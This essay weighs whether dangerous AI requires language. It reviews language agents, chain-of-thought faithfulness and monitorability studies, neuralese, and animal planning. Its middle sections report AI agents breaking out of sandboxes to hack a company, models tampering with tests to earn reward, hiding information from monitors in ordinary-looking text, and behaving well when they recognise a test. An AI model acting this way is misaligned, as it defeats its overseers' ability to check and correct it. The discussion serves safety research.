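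Aguirre doesn't list language among the three properties, but no other training material has yet given machines nearly as much breadth as text has. His account, Carlsmith's conditions and the classic arguments don't specify how a system would get its abilities. They give good reason to deny that danger requires language by definition, but no reason to think that anyone could build a dangerous planner without it.

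### Abstract skills came first

Language models have acquired abilities in nearly the reverse of evolution's order. They could write essays and pass exams while robots still struggled to clear a table. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean to 76,000. Only four months earlier, LeCun had complained that there was still no domestic robot.

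This supports half of Moravec's argument. He correctly predicted that abstract reasoning would be easier for machines than perception and movement. When Patel remarked how strange it is that AI can do mathematics but lacks the continual learning that all mammals have, Sutton called this "Moravec's paradox". Moravec's claim that reasoning works only on top of an animal's skills has held up much less well. If it were true, a system with no body and no squirrel-like stage in its development should not be proving famous theorems.

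A defender could answer that the system borrowed those skills. People with bodies wrote its training text, and Sutton says that a language model imitates things that have a model of the world, namely people. That may well be where the knowledge came from, but it means developers can use the results of animal evolution without repeating it, so they don't have to build a system with a squirrel's abilities first.

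On mathematics, Sutton answers that finding a proof resembles ordinary planning because the rules are known in advance, whereas the consequences of actions in the real world have to be learned. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that in June 2026 he went further and argued that generative AI cannot make real discoveries, because it cannot evaluate its own output. The Riemann proof refutes that claim. A proof checker can do much of the evaluating, and the result is still a real discovery. His objection has more force where no checker exists. For example, no program can check within seconds whether an AI system's plan for taking over a government would work.

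Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, explains the reversed order in *Animals vs Ghosts*, a reply to Sutton. He points out that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It can't have learned this by trial and error, because an animal that twitched its muscles at random would not get very far. Evolution had already developed most of the ability and stored it in DNA, so animals such as squirrels are poor examples of intelligence learned from scratch.

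An untrained neural network has billions of parameters and inherits nothing from evolution. Nobody is going to rerun evolution for it, but learning to imitate the vast number of documents on the internet gives it a useful starting point. Karpathy calls this stage "our crappy evolution". Developers then add reinforcement learning, which is closer to how Sutton thinks animals learn. Karpathy compares the resulting models to ghosts rather than animals, because they are imperfect replicas distilled from what people have written. He thinks further training might make them more like animals, or that they might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds and still change the world.

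Karpathy agrees with Sutton that animals don't learn from examples of correct behaviour the way language models do, and he thinks AI agents still lack several ideas that developers could take from animals. But he rejects the assumption that there is only one place to start. In evolution, goals came before language, whereas AI developers started with language and added goals afterwards. Even Sutton granted that a model trained on mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof.

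The added goals started to matter sooner than Karpathy expected. In October 2025, he said that AI agents "just don't work" as replacements for employees and that fixing their problems would take about a decade. Simon Willison, a programmer who quoted these remarks, noted that coding agents were already useful. The following July, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and said that the agents had done exactly what people asked them to do.

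LeCun may be right that the agents had no goals of their own. But breaking into a company's systems usually takes several steps, each of which depends on what the last one revealed, and it is hard to see how agents could do that without some idea of what their actions would do. This seems to conflict with his remark at Brown, three months earlier, that almost no agents can predict the outcome of their actions. Their foresight is probably uneven, because they know a great deal about computers, which run on code that people wrote and documented, and much less about physical objects such as bottles and stairs.

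An AI system does not need a cat's abilities before it can do serious damage through a computer. The claim that animal-like skills must come first is still somewhat plausible for harms that require capable robots. The claim that planning matters is better supported. Chatbots were already fluent in 2023, and they became able to break into a company's computer systems largely through training and tools for carrying out tasks. But their general knowledge also improved over the same period, so planning doesn't explain all of the change.

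Sutton's remaining objection is that a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed once it is in use. Karpathy answers that models also adapt to the input they are given and can keep notes in files. Notes are probably enough for a break-in that takes a few days. But a system trying to hold power for years would face opponents who kept changing their methods, and nobody has shown that a model with fixed weights and good notes could keep up with them.

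## The case that language makes AI safer than the alternatives

A third view is that language makes AI agents safer. Its proponents accept that a capable agent could be dangerous, but they expect one that works in sentences to be easier to instruct, understand and correct than an equally capable one that doesn't. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini give the most detailed defence of this view in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023).

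### An agent whose goals are sentences

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the term "language agent" for a system with a language model at its core and one or more text files. The files contain sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. An ordinary program controls which sentences the model receives and what happens to its replies.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written life story that includes a job, relationships and goals. The program then does four things over and over:

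1. It records what the resident observes, as sentences in a growing "memory stream".
2. It asks the language model which memories are important and which bear on the present situation.
3. It asks the model to draw general conclusions, for example about the resident's values or friendships, and stores those too.
4. It asks the model for a plan for the day, stores it, and revises it as things happen.

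"Generative Agents: Interactive Simulacra of Human Behavior" (2023) describes a simulated town whose residents were controlled by a version of GPT-3.5. One resident, Sam Moore, began the day planning to run in a local election, and by evening other residents were discussing his chances. The language model had no lasting memory, so the software saved each resident's experiences and plans to a file in plain English and included relevant entries in the model's prompts. Anyone could read Sam's file to see what he was planning.

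### Three problems that sentences might ease

Developers who train an agent by reinforcement learning usually have to express its goal as a mathematical function, which may reward something they didn't want. In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead, which also raised its underside. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a user can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one. The agent's language model has learned enough about bricks to interpret this as a request to stack them, not to flip one over.

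Even a good reward can teach an agent the wrong goal if two things occur together in training but not afterwards. For example, agents that had learned to open chests kept collecting keys they had no use for. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini worry that an agent that treats a means as an end in this way might pursue power for its own sake, because power is a means to so many ends. A language agent that has learned that keys are for opening chests should stop collecting them once it has enough.

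The third problem is that neural networks are hard to interpret. In a 2016 match, AlphaGo made a move that live commentators thought was a mistake, but it proved pivotal to AlphaGo's victory. There was no written record of the reason for the move that anyone could check. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that the model inside a language agent is just as opaque, but they think this matters less than it seems, because we can't read people's neurons either and still predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires.

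They also consider a hard case in which a deep-sea mining vehicle, out of contact with its owners, meets an unknown intelligent species that the mining harms. They concede that a language agent controlling the vehicle might keep mining, as a person might, but they think it would at least write down its reasons.

Recent models support the argument about instructions, because they understand most requests at least as well as a human stranger would. The argument about interpretability depends on whether the sentences determine what the agent does.

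### The tenfold estimate

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that language agents should cut our estimate of the risk from AGI by roughly a factor of ten. They start from Carlsmith's probabilities for four claims that together imply an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Each probability assumes that someone has built AGI and that the earlier claims are true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judge that language agents make the first and third claims "very substantially" less likely and the second "moderately" less likely, and they give two examples of what those words might mean.

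| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Small reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They end up permanently disempowering humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

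In the last column, "very substantially" means a 50% cut and "moderately" a 25% cut, so the risk is 0.20 × 0.49 × 0.20 × 0.95, or about 1.9%, which is roughly a fivefold reduction. The other example gives a 200-fold reduction, and the headline tenfold reduction lies between the two.

The reductions probably aren't independent, so multiplying them overstates the total reduction. If language agents turn out to be hard to make safe, a likely reason is that their stored sentences don't show what they are doing. In that case, reading the sentences wouldn't help anyone stop the agents, and the reduction in the third row would mostly disappear too. Suppose the risk is 0.05% if the sentences are trustworthy and 10% if they aren't. Someone who is 80% confident that they are trustworthy should put the overall risk at about 2%, and would need to be a little over 90% confident to put it at 1%, a tenfold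 reduction.

The estimate also assumes that AGI will be built. If language is what makes AGI achievable, a tenfold rise in the chance of building it, say from 5% to 50%, could cancel a tenfold fall in the risk from AGI. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to spread partly because they are more capable than rival systems. So language could make AI safer than an equally capable alternative and still leave the world in more danger than if nobody had built such capable systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also set aside deliberate misuse, but an agent that understands instructions well is also more useful to a criminal.

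### LaCroix's argument that alignment requires language

In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), the philosopher Travis LaCroix makes the stronger claim that when the stakes are high, people can't get an AI system to act on their values unless they and the system can communicate in language.

He starts from what economists call the principal-agent problem. A driver (the principal) takes a car to a mechanic (the agent), who says that several parts need replacing. The mechanic may want to run up the bill, but that alone isn't enough to cause trouble. If the driver knew everything the mechanic knew, the driver could insist on a contract that paid only for necessary repairs. Slightly shortened, LaCroix's argument runs:

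1. Principal-agent problems come mainly from one side's lack of information.
2. Aligning an AI system with human values is a problem of the same kind.
3. Solving such a problem requires a way to pass on information, and harder problems require richer ways.
4. Language is uniquely rich, because people can combine a limited number of words into an unlimited number of messages.
5. So aligning AI in the hardest cases requires language.

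LaCroix doubts that a machine could learn what people value by watching them, because many different goals could explain the same behaviour. Someone who eats a third biscuit may be hungry, or may be trying to please the host. People also act against their own values, and when the stakes are high there may not be time to watch enough people.

The first premise is weakest for AI systems that have become more powerful than their owners, which is the case that matters most. A perfectly informed driver can hold a mechanic to a contract because courts will enforce it, but perhaps nobody could enforce anything against such a system. The mechanic also uses language to overcharge the driver. LaCroix can accept this, since he claims only that language is necessary for alignment, not that it is enough. His argument makes it plausible that we couldn't explain complicated wishes to a machine without language,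 though a chess program doesn't need such an explanation.

Bostrom suggested that a machine with full command of language would already be at or near human level in everything else. LaCroix noticed that, if so, developers could align a system robustly only after building one they might be unable to control. Bostrom's suggestion now looks too strong, because chatbots were fluent in 2023 but still lacked many other human abilities. LaCroix himself denied that language models have language at all, because he thought users read meaning into mere correlations. That view is hard to maintain now that models carry out long written instructions, and his argument about alignment requires only that the information gets across.

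### Hidden goals, rewards and human vices

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether a future language model with its own goals might write a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly served those goals. They reply that the model has no information that its answers are steering an agent. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the memory file, where people could read it.

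This reply has weakened because models now learn from text what AI agents are and how developers test them, so nobody can count on their ignorance. Roger and Greenblatt have also shown that a language model can hide information in text that looks ordinary to a human reader. A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper questioned how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text can capture. If it captures little, a planner that relies on its files will be at a disadvantage, and developers will be tempted to let the model work in some other way.

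Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommended investing in language agents instead of reinforcement learning, but developers combined the two. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, credits reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on data. Training therefore uses a mathematical reward again, although users never see it. A programmer still asks in English for a bug to be fixed, but if training rewarded the model whenever the software passed its tests, the model may have learned to tamper with the tests. Unlike the agent that flipped the Lego brick, which had no idea what people wanted, a model that tampers with tests may know what the programmer wants and do something else anyway, and a clearer instruction won't fix that.

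Goldstein has since acknowledged the difficulty. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that imitating people gives language models roughly human goals, but that reinforcement learning may push them towards the strange strategies of systems like AlphaZero.

Salib and Goldstein add that human-like goals aren't safe either. People are fairly well aligned with each other, but they still rob each other and go to war, partly because they compete for scarce resources. AI systems may compete with us in the same way. Salib and Goldstein propose giving sufficiently capable systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits, so that the systems gain more by cooperating than by fighting. This is close to the legal recognition that Harari fears would let AI gain power.

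One can reply that human vices are at least familiar. Auditors know what embezzlement looks like, but they would have no experience with the vices of a mind that learned nothing from humans. However, audits and courts developed to deal with people, who work slowly and can't copy themselves.

### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reflects what determines its answer. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding a suggested answer to the question. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes gave that answer and justified it without mentioning the suggestion. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't worried, because they thought nobody would give a language agent such slanted prompts and because GPT-4 did better when they tried it. But agents now read websites and emails, which often contain slanted text, and newer models have the same problem.

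Most later studies use the same design. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the file's metadata. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The acknowledgment rate in those cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended more on who made the model and how they trained it than on the model's size.

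A simple keyword count in Young's study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. Overseers who can read the notes therefore learn much more than users who see only the answer. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Hints are also an unusually hard test for written reasoning, because a model can follow one without much thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) explains why long plans are different. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass information upwards through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a piece of a word. Results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the text the model has written. A calculation with enough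 steps that depend on earlier ones therefore has to go through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two long numbers. A plan to break into a company's network is more likely to show up in the written reasoning than a hint's slight influence on a model's answer.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests 16 leading models to find what share of their written steps the answer depends on. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, the share was below 18%. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it was between 74% and 88% on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. The low figures are less alarming than they look, because the tasks included school mathematics and judging whether a text is positive or negative, which a strong model can do without notes. The paper credits reinforcement learning for the good results of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The training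 that brought back the problem of faulty rewards thus seems to have made some models' notes more informative, although Grok-4 and Gemini showed no such benefit.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that the less certain a model was of its answer, the less faithfully its reasoning accounted for that answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. The reasoning given for correct answers was not consistently more faithful than the reasoning given for wrong ones. The text is therefore least useful to reviewers when the model is unsure, which is probably when they need it most.

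A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it is an imperfect record. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading this reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only the model's actions and outputs.

### Reasoning in internal vectors

Every language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, and turns the result into words only at the end of each pass through its layers. Oversight depends on how much the model can work out before it has to write something down. Researchers call extended reasoning that stays in vectors "neuralese".

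Leading models still write out much of their reasoning in readable language, but at least one now does more of it internally. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that GPT-6 Astra uses a technique that reveals less of its thinking. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that this technique, called recurrent depth, runs some of the same layers several times so that a model can think more before it writes the next note to itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that Astra still has to write a good deal down. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses from his remark that Astra repeats its layers three or four times, compared with up to 64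 times in a research model called Huginn. Raschka, an AI researcher, notes that repeating layers doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, and that making a model larger would also reduce its need to write out its reasoning.

In OpenAI's own tests, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Astra may also misbehave less. In a test of whether models exceed their instructions when a task is difficult or impossible, OpenAI reports that Astra never went beyond the authorised target, while its predecessor did so 48% of the time. But a model might pass such a test because it recognised that it was being tested, and reading its reasoning is one of the main ways to find out.

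Models' reasoning is becoming less readable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing out any steps. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase models' control over how their reasoning looks. The first finding is a problem for the third view, because it means that a model relies less on language for thinking as it gets better at language.

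Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it helped with all three. Developers can also try to read the vectors directly. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) describes the J-lens, a technique Anthropic developed to examine the internal computations of its Claude models. If tools like this become reliable, written reasoning will matter less for oversight. But such tools would probably be harder to use on a system like AlphaGo, whose concepts need not correspond to any human word.

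An agent that reasoned entirely in vectors could still take instructions in English, so the advantage in the Lego example would remain, but people would lose the advantage of being able to read its plans. In the more cautious of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's two examples, resetting the third probability to Carlsmith's 0.40 doubles the risk of catastrophe to 3.7%.

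## Animals that perceive and move superbly but do not plan far ahead

An animal can seem clever without planning much. Some of the most accurate hunters look less than a second ahead, and one of the rules they follow is simple enough to guide a missile. So although Sutton's squirrel and LeCun's cat are meant to show how much intelligence an animal can have without words, superb perception and movement are poor evidence that an animal or a robot can make the kind of plans Carlsmith worries about.

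### Dragonflies

Dragonflies that hunt from a perch catch 83% to 97% of the prey they pursue, according to studies cited in *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* (Bomphrey, Nakata and colleagues, 2016). A chase typically lasts no more than 400 milliseconds. The dragonfly flies to where the prey will be and approaches from below and behind, where the prey can't see it.

A dragonfly starts predicting its prey's movement before it leaves the perch. Lin and Leonardo (2017), in *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception*, found that a dragonfly times its take-off so that it is in the air as the prey passes overhead. Its visual neurons need about 25 milliseconds to respond, its legs and wings need another 50, and it is fully airborne 65 milliseconds after that, so it must predict at least 140 milliseconds ahead.

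During the chase, the dragonfly also predicts the effects of its own movements. When it turns its body, it turns its head to keep the prey from seeming to jump across its field of view. The head movement lags by only about 4 milliseconds, which is too fast to be a reaction to what the dragonfly sees. According to HHMI, the American research institute where these experiments took place, dragonflies also turned to line themselves up when the prey had not changed course. They use vision to correct for surprises, such as a sudden swerve.

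Lin and Leonardo then presented large beads that were far away and moving fast, which can look the same to a dragonfly as small flies nearby. The dragonflies readily chased the beads but caught none, and always gave up well before reaching them. To catch the fastest beads, a dragonfly would have had to fly at about 14 metres per second, and the fastest the researchers had seen one fly was 4 metres per second. Dragonflies seem to choose targets by apparent size and speed, without working out the real distance. This usually works because, in nature, most things that look right to a dragonfly are insects it can catch.

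### Bats and falcons

A bat finds insects by listening for echoes of its own calls, so it gets a series of snapshots instead of a continuous view. *Adaptive Echolocation and Flight Behaviors in Bats Can Inspire Technology Innovations* puts the total delay between a call and the bat's response at up to 100 milliseconds. In that time, an insect flying at one metre per second moves 10 centimetres.

*Bat target tracking strategies for prey interception* (Salles, Diebold and Moss, 2021) proposes that a bat estimates the insect's velocity from its last five echoes and aims ahead of it. Perched bats behaved this way when they followed a moving target with their heads. The evidence from flying bats is less clear, because a bat that kept the insect in a constant direction would follow a similar path without any internal model of the insect's motion.

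*Unpredictable prey motion shapes behavior across time scales* (Cadigan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how bats respond when their forecasts fail. Three big brown bats sat on a platform while a motor pulled a mealworm towards them from three metres away. The mealworm came straight to the bat in 304 trials and unexpectedly reversed direction in 557. When the movement was unpredictable, the bats made more bursts of rapid calls and waited until the mealworm was closer before switching to the behaviour they use for capture. They dealt with uncertainty by collecting more information and committing later, which a bat could do without imagining several possible futures.

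Falcons may need even less foresight. *Hawks steer attacks using a guidance system tuned for close pursuit* reports that peregrines follow the same steering law as homing missiles:

turning rate = N × rate at which the direction to the prey changes

If N is 3 and the direction to the prey is swinging by 10 degrees per second, the falcon turns at 30 degrees per second. The law works because when two steadily moving objects are on a collision course, the direction from one to the other stays constant. Sailors use the same fact to tell whether another ship will hit them. The falcon only has to keep cancelling the swing, and doesn't have to predict where the prey will be.

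Gyrfalcons without hunting experience also follow this law, with a lower N, according to *Attack behaviour in naive gyrfalcons is modelled by the same guidance law*. Hawks that attack dense swarms of bats appear to use an even simpler method, aiming at a fixed point in the swarm. *Raptors avoid the confusion effect by targeting fixed points* analysed 62 attacks and found no evidence that the hawks had steered after the particular bat they tried to grab.

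### A spider that chooses its route in advance

*Portia*, a genus of small jumping spiders that eat other spiders, looks much more like a planner. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which each spider stood on a tower from which it could see two walkways, one leading to prey and the other to dead leaves. Water, which *Portia* avoids, surrounded the apparatus. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down and walk away from it to find the start of the right walkway. The experimenters removed the prey and leaves once the spider had left the tower, so it could not check its course by looking. The correct walkway was chosen by 251 spiders and the wrong one by only 15. None had been trained, and each took the test once.

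The ability appears across different arrangements and species. Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, tested 624 spiders on 12 arrangements, some of which required walking past the start of the wrong route. They looked for a simple rule to explain the spiders' choices and found none. Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, found that all 15 spider-eating species they tested favoured the correct walkway.

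*Portia* also adjusts when the situation changes. *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (Cross and Jackson, 2019) reports that when spiders had a single roundabout walkway, 38 of 60 headed for it. When the researchers added a direct causeway, 49 of 60 went straight towards the prey. When the spiders saw pieces of leaf instead of prey, none took the roundabout route.

*Portia* also remembers what it is hunting. Cross and colleagues describe an experiment in which a shutter hid the prey for 90 seconds. Fewer spiders attacked when the prey that reappeared was a different species or colour, but turning the same prey to face another way made no difference. In another experiment, spiders reacted to a change in the number of prey up to 21 minutes after first seeing them.

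Cross and colleagues conclude that *Portia* works out solutions internally before it acts. The spider might instead trace the walkway with its eyes from the prey back to the start, then remember where to begin. That would take memory and an orderly search, but the spider would not have to imagine itself walking each route. Jumping spiders of the genus *Phidippus* use a simpler method. Hill found in *Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus* that they head for a part of the plant that may lead to the prey, while remembering where the prey is.

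Even on the generous reading, *Portia* plans only a journey that takes minutes, towards an innate goal, which is far from open-ended planning.

### Three kinds of controller

An error-correcting controller, such as a falcon following the missile law, compares the current situation with a target and acts to reduce the difference. A dragonfly is a more sophisticated one because it also predicts how its movements will change what it sees. But as far as anyone has shown, it predicts only the result of the movement it is making and does not compare several it might make.

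Another kind of controller learns values. After each attempt, it updates its estimate of how good an action is:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose a rat presses a lever and gets food worth 1 every time. If α is 0.1, the lever's value rises from 0 to 0.1 after one press, 0.19 after two and about 0.65 after ten. This simple form of associative learning can produce very skilled behaviour, but if the food becomes poisonous, the lever keeps its high value until the rat presses it again and is poisoned.

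A simulator tries out options in a world model before acting. It could work out that the lever produces food, that the food is now bad, and that pressing is therefore pointless.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used this difference to test rats in 1981. They trained the rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unappealing by pairing them with illness, away from the lever. When the rats could press the lever again, without receiving any pellets, they pressed less. A pure value learner would have carried on, because pressing had never made it ill. Adams later found that rats with much longer training did carry on, so rats can use either kind of control. Some AI systems, such as AlphaZero, combine the two.

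### Rats running through routes

The lever test shows that rats can use knowledge about outcomes, but it doesn't show that they simulate anything step by step, which behaviour alone can rarely show. Collaro, Barton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring episodic memory and mental time travel* that people can often tell which of two scenes they saw first by how strong each memory feels, without mentally returning to either scene. An animal could pass a similar test in the same way.

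Brain recordings give more direct evidence. The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when a rat is in a particular spot, so researchers can tell from their activity which place the brain is representing. Adam Johnson and David Redish reported in 2007 that while rats paused at a fork in a maze, the represented place sometimes moved ahead of the animal, down one branch and then the other.

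In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found something similar in an open arena. Just before a rat set off for a remembered food site, its place cells often fired in a sequence that traced a path there. This happened even when the rat had never gone from that start to that goal before, so the sequences could not all have been replays of earlier journeys.

There is strong evidence that rats represent routes they are not currently taking, but only suggestive evidence that they choose by comparing them. In a 2021 study of rats in a maze with many arms, Anna Gillespie and colleagues found that the places replayed before a choice did not predict it. Replay favoured places where the rat had found food before and places it had not visited recently, which suggests that replay helps to store memories. The activity at the fork may work differently from this kind of replay. If rats do compare routes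 to decide, comparing options does not require language, at least over a few metres of maze.

### When planning pays

If simulation is so useful, why does a dragonfly do so well without it? Ugurcan Mugan and Malcolm MacIver offered an explanation in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (2020). They modeled a prey animal that had to cross a grid to reach safety while a predator hunted it. Before each move, the prey could imagine a number of possible futures, including what the predator might do, and pick the move with the best outcome. They varied how many futures the prey could imagine, how far it could see, and how cluttered the grid was.

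Imagining more futures barely improved the prey's survival in conditions like open water, where animals see only a short distance. By the time the prey saw the predator, it needed a fast reaction more than a good plan. Planning also helped little on bare ground, where the prey could see far but had nowhere to hide, and in dense clutter, where neither animal could see far. It helped most in a patchy landscape like a savanna, where the prey could spot the predator from a distance and use the cover to hide.

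Mugan and MacIver suggest that the move onto land may have favoured the evolution of planning in vertebrates. Their simulation shows where planning would be useful, but not that it evolved for that reason. They also gave the prey the ability to plan without modelling the brain tissue that a real animal has to grow and feed.

The idea fits the hunters above fairly well. In Lin and Leonardo's experiments, a dragonfly took off when a fruit fly was on average 36 centimetres away and caught it about a third of a second later, which leaves little time to compare plans. *Portia* has longer to think. Tarsitano and Jackson note that jumping spiders can recognise motionless animals up to 30 body lengths away, and that many live among stones and vegetation, where there is often no direct path to the prey.

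### A proposed order of capacities

In *A Brief History of Intelligence* (2023), the entrepreneur Max Bennett arranges abilities like these in the order he thinks they arose in the line leading to humans:

1. Steering towards good things and away from bad ones, in the first animals with a left and a right side.
2. Learning from reward by trial and error, in the first vertebrates.
3. Simulating actions before taking them, in early mammals.
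4. Modelling minds, both one's own and others', in early primates.
5. Speaking, in humans.

The first and last steps in this order are the best supported, since very simple animals can steer and only humans have language. The evidence that vertebrates in general learn from reward is also strong. The third step is less certain because it requires early mammals to have had an ability that their ancestors lacked. Recordings from rats support the claim that early mammals had it, but it is harder to show that their ancestors didn't, because a fish that fails a planning test may just not have understood the test. The fourth step depends on disputed experiments about what apes know of other minds.

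The order does not hold for all animals. Bees are not vertebrates, yet they learn from reward, and a honeybee can tell its nestmates the direction and distance of food by dancing. The dance falls far short of language, but it is sophisticated communication in an animal with no known ability to model minds. Octopuses also learn from reward, though their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago and their brains are organised very differently.

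Birds are the biggest problem for the ladder. They lack the layered neocortex that Bennett associates with simulation, but *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) describes parrots and members of the crow family matching great apes on tests that many mammals fail. New Caledonian crows have solved puzzles that required planning three steps ahead, with each part out of sight of the others. Some of the mammals' failures may reflect poor tests, as happened with dogs and hidden objects, but poor tests can't explain the birds' successes. Ravens even hide food as if they knew a rival could see them through a peephole, which looks like the fourth step.

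These abilities may have evolved several times, or their components may be very old. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* argues for shared ancestry, which would make *Portia*'s detours less surprising. Either way, Bennett's list describes the history of one lineage and doesn't establish that each ability requires the one before it.

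## Whether any animal plans for the future

A rat pausing at a fork in a maze represents only the next few metres. The plans in Carlsmith's account span months, so the most relevant experiments are those in which an animal prepares for something hours away. They test for episodic foresight, which means imagining a specific future event and acting now because of it. Burying nuts in autumn doesn't require foresight, since even young squirrels that have never lived through a winter do it.

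Many of these experiments are based on an Estonian folktale that the psychologist Endel Tulving made famous. A girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the dessert because she has no spoon, so the next night she takes a spoon to bed. An animal passes the "spoon test" if it has met a problem it couldn't solve and later, somewhere else, picks up the thing that will solve it. *Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) notes that Tulving insisted on the change of place or context. Without that change, seeing the problem might be enough to prompt the right choice.

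### Apes that came back with the right tool

The best-known test with apes comes from *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call. According to Science News' *Mental Leap*, bonobos and orangutans first learned to get grapes out of a container by pushing a plastic pipe into a slot. Then each ape entered a room where a clear panel blocked the container and the pipe lay beside three useless objects. After the ape went out, the researchers removed everything it had left behind. An hour later they let it back in, with the panel gone. To get the grapes, the ape had to have taken the pipe with it and brought it back.

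Three bonobos and three orangutans had 16 tries each. They succeeded 7 times on average, with individual scores ranging from 2 to 15. The best ape of each species then had to wait overnight, about 14 hours, and still succeeded roughly half the time. One orangutan returned with the wrong object and reshaped it until it worked.

The apes might have carried the tool just because they liked it after it had brought them grapes. Mulcahy and Call tested this with a version in which an ape got a reward for bringing the tool back but had no use for it. Two of four apes never brought it and the other two seldom did, which suggests that apes carry a tool because they have a use for it. But the apes might also have failed to notice that carrying the tool earned the reward. Daniel Povinelli, a sceptic quoted in Science News, objected that the apes had never used the other objects for anything, and that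 most brought the pipe back consistently only from about halfway through, as they would if they were learning a habit.

Other researchers have had mixed results. In 2008, Valérie Dufour and Liesbeth Sterck found that chimpanzees passed a tool test like this one but failed when they had to save an object to trade with a person for food, even after long training in the trade. Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, repeated the trading test with a 15-minute wait at a Swedish zoo where apes often swap objects with their keepers. When the apes could take one object from a tray, a chimpanzee called Manda chose correctly in 9 of 13 trials and made the trade every time. An orangutan called Naong chose correctly in 12 of 13 and traded in 11. A female orangutan also chose well but never traded, because Naong always took the object from her.

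A later study by Marie Bourjade and colleagues found that bonobos and orangutans could save objects to trade but chimpanzees could not. Monkeys have done worse. Osvath and Persson report that capuchins and Tonkean macaques failed the trading test, and that long-tailed macaques carried a tool for later use only after extensive training.

Apes also make tools in advance. Bräuer and Call (2015), in *Apes produce tools for future use*, gave apes time to prepare before they could briefly get food. The task required eight tools, one tool or none, and the apes made tools mainly when they would need them.

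### Ravens that saved stones and bottle caps

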